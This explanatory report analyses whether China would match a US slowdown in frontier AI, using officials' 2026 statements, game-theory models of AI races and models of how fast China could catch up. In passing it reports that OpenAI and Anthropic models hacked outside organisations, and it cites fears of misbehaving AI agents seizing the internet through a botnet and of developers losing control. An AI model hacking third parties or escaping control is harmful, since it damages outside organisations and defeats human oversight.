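# Whether China and other rival states would reciprocate a United States slowdown in frontier AI

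## The claim that China would not slow down, and what it assumes

American officials and technology companies often argue that the United States cannot slow the development of its most capable artificial intelligence because China, its main rival in the field, would not slow down too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with Beijing, said at a public event on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). He also warned that if China won the AI race, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). American labs fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, even though employees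 and chief executives at those labs were by then asking for a slower pace.

President Donald Trump rejected new limits on AI several times in September. In Ireland on September 13, he accepted that AI needs some regulation but worried about losing America's edge over China, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). On September 26, just after a three-day summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

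Bessent and Trump rejected a slowdown for different reasons. Bessent predicted that China would not slow down, so his stated objection would no longer apply if China were willing to. The Center for American Progress recognized that possibility, but also the pessimistic one that Washington's calculation would stay the same whatever China did. Trump's reason fits the pessimistic reading better, because a president who wants to keep a lead for its own sake has no obvious use for a rival's offer to slow down.

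Both have since softened their tone, but neither has changed his position on speed. By September 16, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The dialogue he described in November includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, Business Standard, 2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

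### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Developers train it by running enormous numbers of calculations over text and other data. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run such models. American companies have better access to compute than Chinese ones. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the American lead rests mainly on that advantage and may not last (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

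Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called weights. The leading American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, generally keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have concentrated on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run and the developer cannot take back.

Distillation means training an AI model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The US government accuses Chinese firms of doing this to American models and regards it as theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). The practice matters for a slowdown because a developer that learns from a rival's models depends to some degree on the rival continuing to improve them.

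An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, which ABC News covered in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules target Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries, and they require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences. Controls can also apply to models. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as Goldstein recounts. A government can slow its own AI development and use export controls to slow a rival's at the same time, and the size of the gap afterwards depends on both policies.

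### What a slowdown could consist of

The mildest form of slowdown is slower pacing, in which companies continue development but take longer between one level of capability and the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has this in mind when he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for companies to take enough time to align their models, or make them behave reliably as their makers intend, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

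A cap on compute would limit the chips or the amount of computation a developer may use, but the developer could still improve its models through better methods. How much a cap would slow progress therefore depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. Anthropic expects that once AI systems can build their own successors, the pace will depend "entirely" on the availability of compute, in a passage that Goldstein quotes. A cap would then limit the pace of progress almost directly, whereas today developers could more easily get around it by improving their methods.

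A full pause stops the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. It uses up a lead faster than any other kind of slowdown, but "stop" is a simpler rule to write down than "go more slowly".

The Center for American Progress describes what amounts to a secret licensing system, through which the Trump administration has delayed or staged the release of American models. Such a system doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can keep training a model that it may not yet sell. The administration has therefore accepted some limits on the release of American models while rejecting limits on the speed of their development.

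Any of these measures could be unilateral, conditional or mutual. Unilateral restraint does not depend on what anyone else does. Conditional restraint starts, or continues, only if the rival does something specified in return. In mutual restraint, both states slow down at the same time, normally under an agreement, and each needs a way to check on the other.

"The Chinese won't pause" is a different prediction for each kind of restraint. For unilateral restraint, it means that Beijing would not follow an American example. For conditional restraint, it means that Beijing would refuse to slow down even if refusing brought the Americans back to full speed. For mutual restraint, it means that China would decline to sign an agreement, or would sign and cheat. Bessent did not specify which he meant. The difference matters because a rival has the least reason to hold back when the other side will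 slow down regardless, so a China that ignored a unilateral pause might still accept a bargain.

### Four possible responses

China might respond to an American slowdown with comparable restraint, or it might carry on unchanged. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects something like the second outcome. "China does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments," he said in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), adding that Xi "will pursue his own agenda". On that view, an American slowdown would have little influence on Beijing's decision.

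American officials worry most that China would speed up. If the Chinese government saw the United States standing still, it might decide that it could take the lead, and put more money, chips and people into doing so. Anthropic has acknowledged this temptation in its discussion of what a verified pause would require, writing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

The remaining possibility is that Chinese developers might slow down without any decision in Beijing, because they would have fewer published American ideas to learn from and no stronger American models to distil. The effect would probably come late, since a follower can keep learning from the leader's existing work until it nears the stalled frontier. The effect should be considerable if Chinese progress owes a great deal to distillation, though the officials who make that accusation seldom draw this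 conclusion.

These responses can occur together. Beijing might order an acceleration that its laboratories could not deliver because they lacked enough chips and American models to imitate. It might announce restraint while one laboratory continued in secret. American observers could also mistake involuntary slowing for a deliberate decision to match the United States.

### The premises of the claim

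Bessent went directly from what China would do to what America cannot do. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

- China would not match an American slowdown.
- China could overtake the United States before the slowdown had done its work.
- Falling behind would cost the United States more than the slowdown saves.

China could refuse to match an American slowdown and still not overtake the United States. Bessent has put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. If the lead is six months, American developers could stop for four months to build and test better safeguards and still be two months ahead at the end, even if China did not slow down. This assumes that China's speed equals the normal American one.

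In general, the lead that remains after a slowdown is L − (c − u) × T, where L is the initial lead in months, T is the length of the slowdown in months, and u and c are the American and Chinese speeds during it, as fractions of the normal American speed. In the example, this is 6 − (1 − 0) × 4 = 2. If the Americans had gone at half speed for the four months instead of stopping, they would have lost only two months of their lead. If China had sped up by half in response to the full pause, it would have caught up on the last day.

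The same arithmetic can support Bessent. If the lead is three months, the four-month pause puts China a month ahead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and a lead of three to six months could not cover that much delay unless China matched it or slowed for some other reason. The calculation also assumes that a country six months behind needs six months to catch up, when it could need more or less. Still, whether the United States "can't pause" depends on the length of the pause, which Bessent did not specify. Trump's belief that America leads "by a lot" is also awkward for Bessent's argument, since a bigger lead leaves more room to slow down.

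Whether China would match an American slowdown and whether it could overtake the United States may also depend on each other. In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, a slowdown that erased the lead would also remove China's motive for joining in. Someone who thinks Beijing mainly fears an American attempt at dominance would predict that such a slowdown would make China more willing to join.

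Comparing the risk of a Chinese victory with the harm a slowdown could prevent is the hardest part. If nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, almost no gain in safety could justify a serious risk of one. Trump reaches the same conclusion by discounting the dangers. He attributes the warnings to "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen", in which case a slowdown would prevent little harm. He also thinks winning would help to deal with the risks. Amodei thinks a slowdown could prevent much more harm. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A danger of that size might justify giving up some of the US lead.

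How much the United States would lose by falling behind depends on whether a lead in AI can become permanent. If the lead can change hands, a few months in second place would be a commercial setback and perhaps a military one, but the United States could recover. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, the first country to reach that point might pull ahead for good, and a few weeks could decide the outcome. But the prospect of self-improving AI is also the main reason people give for slowing down, because developers might lose control of such systems. It makes both falling behind and hurrying more dangerous, so it cannot by itself establish which is the greater risk.

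Even if all three premises hold, they are an argument only against a slowdown that China does not join. If both countries agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement, China would not gain on the United States, and the dispute would be about whether each could detect cheating by the other.

### The kinds of evidence

No state has yet deliberately slowed its frontier AI development and waited to see how its rivals responded. The closest precedents are pauses by companies. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. Both companies stopped training new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. They paused because of their own security problems and made no offer to Beijing, so China's behaviour during the pauses is weak evidence of how it would respond to a US government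 policy.

The available evidence is therefore indirect. Evidence on whether China would match a US slowdown includes formal models of strategic choice, theories of how rival states read each other's concessions, past cases in which one rival held back first, the record of what Chinese officials have said and done, and the talks of 2026. Official statements are easy to make, and the historical cases involve technologies with different properties. Anthropic has pointed out, for example, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Measurements of how far Chinese models and chips trail American ones help show whether and how soon China could overtake the United States, but not what it intends to do. Surveys record what experts expect, and simulation exercises record what players do under invented conditions. There is no comparable body of data on how harmful falling behind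 would be, and people's estimates depend closely on how dangerous they believe advanced AI to be and how much they fear Chinese power.

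## Game theory: when one state's restraint changes another's best choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If analysts assume a government's preferences, they can use game theory to work out what that government would do, and therefore what China would have to want for Bessent's prediction to come true. They cannot use it to establish whether China would match an American slowdown, because that depends on what the Chinese government actually wants.

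### Three versions of one game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between pausing frontier AI development and advancing it. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. For now, the numbers matter only for how each country ranks the four outcomes.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
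| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US advances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government would most like to advance while the other pauses (a payoff of 4) and would least like to pause alone (a payoff of 1). China does better by advancing whether the United States pauses (4 instead of 3) or advances (2 instead of 1). The same reasoning applies to the United States, so both advance and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that neither side can risk stopping usually have it in mind.

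Chinese leaders may rank the outcomes differently. Here are China's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and in two other games.

| | Both pause | Only China advances | Both advance | Only China pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma or assurance game, is named for two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In the AI version, if the United States pauses, China gets a payoff of 4 by pausing and 3 by advancing, so it pauses. If the United States advances, China gets 2 by advancing and 1 by pausing, so it advances. Both sides pausing and both sides advancing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

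In deadlock, China advances whatever the United States does and prefers a race to a joint pause. A unilateral American pause does not change China's choice in deadlock or in the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives China its favourite outcome. In the stag hunt, the same pause can lead China to switch from advancing to pausing.

A conditional pause would work in the prisoner's dilemma too. If the United States can see what China is doing and resumes as soon as China advances, China can't stay ahead alone for long and must choose between a joint pause and a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, China pauses because a joint pause is worth 3 to it and a race is worth 2. In deadlock those payoffs are reversed, so China rejects the offer.

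Even in the stag hunt, China's leaders will pause only if they are confident enough that the United States has really stopped. Let *p* be the probability they assign to that. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to them and advancing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so they pause if *p* is above one half. If pausing alone would be a catastrophe for China, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven-eighths.

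### Races in which safety costs speed

These payoffs leave out why advancing is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the danger in an early model of an AI race. Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

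For two teams with full enmity and capabilities that vary at random between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, and 67% if each knows its own, whether or not it also knows its rival's. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero if neither team knows either capability, to 56% if each knows only its own, and to 42% if each knows both.

When capabilities are public, the leading team's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, or how much teams mind losing to each other. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. A leader can therefore show some restraint without any promise from its rival, and more if it is further ahead or minds losing less. But the teams choose simultaneously, so none of them can observe another's restraint and respond to it.

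*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An American pause that turned a wide gap into a narrow one could therefore intensify the race.

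Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give a similar reason for concern about a long pause. In their model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If China's caution depended on being behind, an American pause that let it catch up would remove that reason for caution.

### The case that a superintelligence race is a trust dilemma

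Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of those who advocate an American race to build it, which are that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that these beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

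If the dangers are that great, neither state would want to build superintelligence as long as the other held back, which makes the game a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs to each state of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. They therefore think that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough.

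The 11% figure depends heavily on the assumption that holding back alone is barely worse than a joint race. For a government that rates subjugation at −50 instead of 0, the required confidence is 86%. Another of their examples shows how such a fear can lead to a race. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build. If it were convinced that the chance of China building one was below 10%, it would hold back.

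Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects agreements to fail because "breakout", a secret dash by one side to superintelligence, would be too easy and too rewarding. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him and replies that the temptation depends on the risk of disaster. A state whose rival has stopped should stop too if that risk is above *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad a disaster would be. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing would be doesn't enter the formula, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does affect how sure the state must be that the rival has stopped, so the reply only partly answers Aschenbrenner.

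The same set-up can produce all three games. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −2, disaster −90 and a joint pause 0, and each side has an equal chance of winning a race.

| Perceived risk of disaster | Advance alone | Both advance | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | Deadlock |
| 7% | 3.0 | −2.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −5.0 | −10.1 | −15.2 | Stag hunt |

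The two governments may also disagree about whether they want a joint pause. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race, losing is worth −10 and the risk of disaster is 5%. A race is then worth 1.2 to the United States and −10.2 to China, compared with 0 for a joint pause. The United States would then be the one to refuse an agreement, which fits Trump's stated reason for not cooperating with China while America is ahead.

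Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, found a similar dividing line in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either sacrifices safety for speed, both lose *c*. A country that stays cautious while its rival speeds up has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2, so both countries would race if the shared loss were 1, but joint caution would be stable if it were 3.

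### When a pause pays for itself

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the follower.
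- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The higher it is, the less a capability advantage determines who wins.

A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses avoids that risk but gives its rival a speed advantage worth 0.15 on the capability scale. It can still win, so a "pause" in this model is closer to slower, safer development than to a complete stop. The formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

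| | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| No gap (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 8.86 | 1.59 |
| Gap of 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.56 |
| Gap of 0.2, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.65 | 2.19 |
| Gap of 0.2, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.70 | 1.57 |

If neither state is ahead, a state would pause alone only if losing control were almost nine times as bad as winning is good. It would match a rival's pause if losing control were just 1.59 times as bad. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

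If the United States leads by 0.2, it can pause while China races and still have a 62% chance of winning, so pausing is in its own interest once *C* reaches 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the United States pauses and China keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.56, both pause out of self-interest, without needing a treaty or trust.

Because of its lead, the United States therefore gives up less by slowing down first, but China is also harder to persuade to follow. China has little chance of winning if both sides pause, so it has more to gain from racing. It is more likely to match the pause if the prize is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Bessent takes the opposite view of the lead, which he sees as the reason Beijing is willing to talk, but he was discussing participation in talks, while the model is about slowing down.

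Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence is largely open letters, polls of Americans and the creation of government safety institutes, mostly in the West. China's response would depend on how harmful its own leaders think a loss of control would be, and this evidence has little bearing on their judgment.

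### Repeated play and tit-for-tat

Governments can revise their AI policies, so each can reward or punish the other. Under tit-for-tat, a state begins by pausing, then copies its rival's previous move. This can sustain a joint pause even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China advances for one round against a tit-for-tat America, then pauses again. It gets 4 in the first round and 1 in the second, when America retaliates, instead of 3 in each. If *q* is the probability that the contest lasts another round, the expected value over these two rounds is 4 + *q* for cheating and 3 + 3*q* for pausing. Pausing is better when *q* is above one half.

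The threat works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If one secret advance could win the contest permanently, the state that cheated would never face retaliation. The incentive to hold back also disappears when both sides know which round is last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither can use it to reward restraint in the round before. The same reasoning removes the incentive in every earlier round.

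In a model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI can arrive by chance in any round and end the game. Suppose that when AGI arrives, racing alone is worth 1 unit more than restraint, even after accounting for the shared risk. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries that must stick to one policy throughout can sustain restraint if it earns them at least 0.11 units more than racing alone in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, restraint must earn them at least 1 unit more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is close.

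Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a contest that continues after one side takes the lead. Two developers choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances steadily at a slower rate than their top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the better model exceeds what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, joint restraint cannot last permanently. When it is moderate, both a race and joint restraint are stable outcomes. When it is high, a permanent race is unstable. The economists had companies in mind, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

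In the moderate case, the leader gains by slowing down only if the follower also slows down once it has caught up. In one example, a leader that slowed down while its rival raced throughout got 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Even when restraint succeeds, the follower races until it catches up, so the United States would have to give up its lead before China reciprocated. But in the model of Stafford and colleagues, catching up can make a follower less cautious. Neither result is a forecast, but they show that two reasonable models can differ on when a follower would show restraint.

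Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose two developers have slowed to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed. If one can secretly return to full speed for six months before the other reacts, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, deals with decisions to stop permanently. When the danger is high, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each keeps going while it waits for the other to stop first.

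### Changing payoffs and changing beliefs

An American pause could change China's choice by changing its payoffs. If Chinese developers rely on American models and research, a pause leaves them less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of catching up. Suppose it lowers China's payoff from advancing alone in the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 2.5. Matching the pause is still worth 3, so China now prefers to match it.

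A pause that would take the United States months to reverse could also make it less dangerous for China to hold back, because China would lose less ground if the United States resumed. In the stag hunt, if China's payoff from pausing alone rises from 1 to 1.5, the probability of American restraint above which China does better by pausing falls from one half to one third.

The other possibility is that the payoffs stay the same but China becomes more confident that the United States will hold back. In the stag hunt, a rise in confidence from 30% to 70% would be enough to change China's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, even certainty would not change it, because advancing while the United States pauses is worth 4 to China and pausing too is worth 3. An announcement alone may not raise China's confidence much. Katzke and Futerman consider public promises a weak form of commitment and doubt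 that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's concern for survival, so they rely on verification.

### How China ranks the outcomes

None of these models measures what Chinese leaders want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival above all. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and Roussel and colleagues assign both countries the same cost of losing control. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although leaders, ministries and companies may want different things.

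China may not rank a race as its best outcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models. If so, China would gain less from being first, and the stag hunt would be more likely to apply.

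But a government that worries little about coming second may also worry little about the danger. With the payoffs used earlier, an American government that put the risk of disaster at 15% would prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. A Chinese government that put the risk at 2% would prefer a race, and would keep advancing even if it were certain that the Americans had stopped.

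## Models of how long a paused leader would stay ahead

The earlier example of a four-month American pause assumed that a country six months behind needs six months to catch up. Amodei reasoned similarly when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that a country two years ahead could perhaps devote six months of its lead to safety. But a six-month lead usually refers to the calendar lag, meaning that China's best models match what American developers had six months ago. The catch-up time is how long China would need to reach the American frontier if American developers stopped. The two are equal only if China would advance as quickly during an American pause as it does while American developers are still advancing.

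Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in which China's progress slows as it catches up, because it has less left to copy.

### Deriving the catch-up time

In the model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader, such as published ideas and the outputs of stronger models. Each month, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining capability gap, *G*. The leader pauses when the gap is *G*₀.

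1. The follower gains *a* + δ*G* each month, so the gap changes at the rate d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*).
2. After *t* months, the gap is *G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.
3. The follower catches up when the gap is zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, *T*\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*).

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the leader's normal speed was also *a* + δ*G*₀, and the calendar lag was *G*₀ / (*a* + δ*G*₀). The catch-up time divided by the lag then depends only on *s*, the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion. It equals −ln(1 − *s*)/*s*. These are the results for the two ends of Bessent's estimate of the American lead:

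| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, three-month lag | Catch-up time, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 15.4 |

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up after the leader stops, which implies that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A four-month pause would leave the United States 2.9 months ahead, compared with two months in the earlier example.

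In the full version of the model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI takes over more of the work. This version puts diffusion's initial share at 81%. It starts at a future point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed.

### Whether diffusion is really four-fifths of China's progress

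Gan took the twelve-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group judged that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from those judgements to the 80%. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%.

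Direct evidence on diffusion is thin. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that distillation could let a laboratory match frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, and calls the evidence "patchy". In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a fourfold saving would double China's speed, and diffusion would account for half of its progress. For diffusion to account for 80%, it would have to make China five times as fast, which would take a 25-fold saving. This suggests that 80% may be too high, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate does not include copied research ideas.

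Estimates of compute support the same conclusion. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. In Gan's main example, the leader is 7.6 times as fast. Gan also modeled followers that do more of their own research. One working at 42% of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one working at 71% catches up in 6.0 months. Parrack's estimate of 1.9 implies a follower working at 53% of the leader's speed, which would catch up in about seven months.

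The essay *America First* suggests that an American slowdown might also slow China, but presents this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether China's catch-up time is closer to six months or to twelve.

The follower in the model is already going as fast as it can and does not react when the leader stops. If China instead doubled the output of its own research during an American pause, the simple formula would cut the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight, though doubling the output would take four times the compute. Theft could shorten the time much more, because diffusion in the model is gradual, while a stolen copy of the weights of the best American AI system would close the gap at once. Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against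 a hostile state, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

### Other estimates

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the lag in two ways. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, measured from when US models reached the same level. The paper also projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its April 2026 release, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

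The eleven-month projection is close to Gan's twelve months, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress with nothing new to copy, because it extends a trend from a period when American models kept improving. The projection is longer than the backward-looking figure because Chinese scores have risen more slowly than American ones and because Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier American trend.

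Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen American advances to stay one or two years behind the United States instead of four or five. Those figures are calendar lags that combine the effects of chips and ideas. They are consistent with China depending heavily on the United States, but they can't be used to calculate how long China would take to catch up if the United States paused.

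### A leader that slows down without stopping

If the leader keeps advancing at a speed ν, the gap *G* changes at the rate ν − *a* − δ*G* and moves towards (ν − *a*)/δ. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If ν is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of development first.

With 80% diffusion, the threshold in the simple version is 20% of the leader's normal speed. At half speed, the American lead would shrink from six months and level off near 2.2 months. In the first section's formula, the lead instead shrinks at a constant rate until it disappears, because that formula leaves out the fading of diffusion.

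In the full version of the model, the leader needs about 13% of its full speed to stay ahead. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, this takes 0.86% of its compute, compared with the 50% it uses for research at full speed. The threshold is so low because Gan assumes the follower's own research is weak. With Parrack's estimate of relative research speed, the leader would need about 53% of its full speed and 14% of its compute. Keeping the lead is also a weak guarantee of safety, because a leader that is barely ahead has almost no time to react if its rival speeds up.

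The same formula shows why the United States would benefit from reducing diffusion well before a pause. If it halved diffusion on the day it stopped, China's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9 in the full model. If it halved diffusion earlier and kept going at full speed, its lead would grow. In the simple version, the lead would approach 12 months and the catch-up time 24, and half of the gain would come within about ten months. Anthropic has argued that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end of that range is plausible in Gan's model if diffusion matters as much as the model assumes.

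### Cheating during a joint pause

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same. Catch-up time is then also the response window, the time the United States would have to discover a secret Chinese advance and restart its own development before China drew level.

Gan treats the decision to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both countries:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A country advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
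| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| A country keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Compared with complying, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if inspectors don't catch it in time and loses 1.5 if they do, because its rival restarts and both end up in a race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. If inspectors uncover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

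Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above the ceiling of 1.5/27, or 0.056. The floor, which is the least monitoring that deters cheating, reaches this ceiling when the window is 6.89 months. With any shorter window, that much monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

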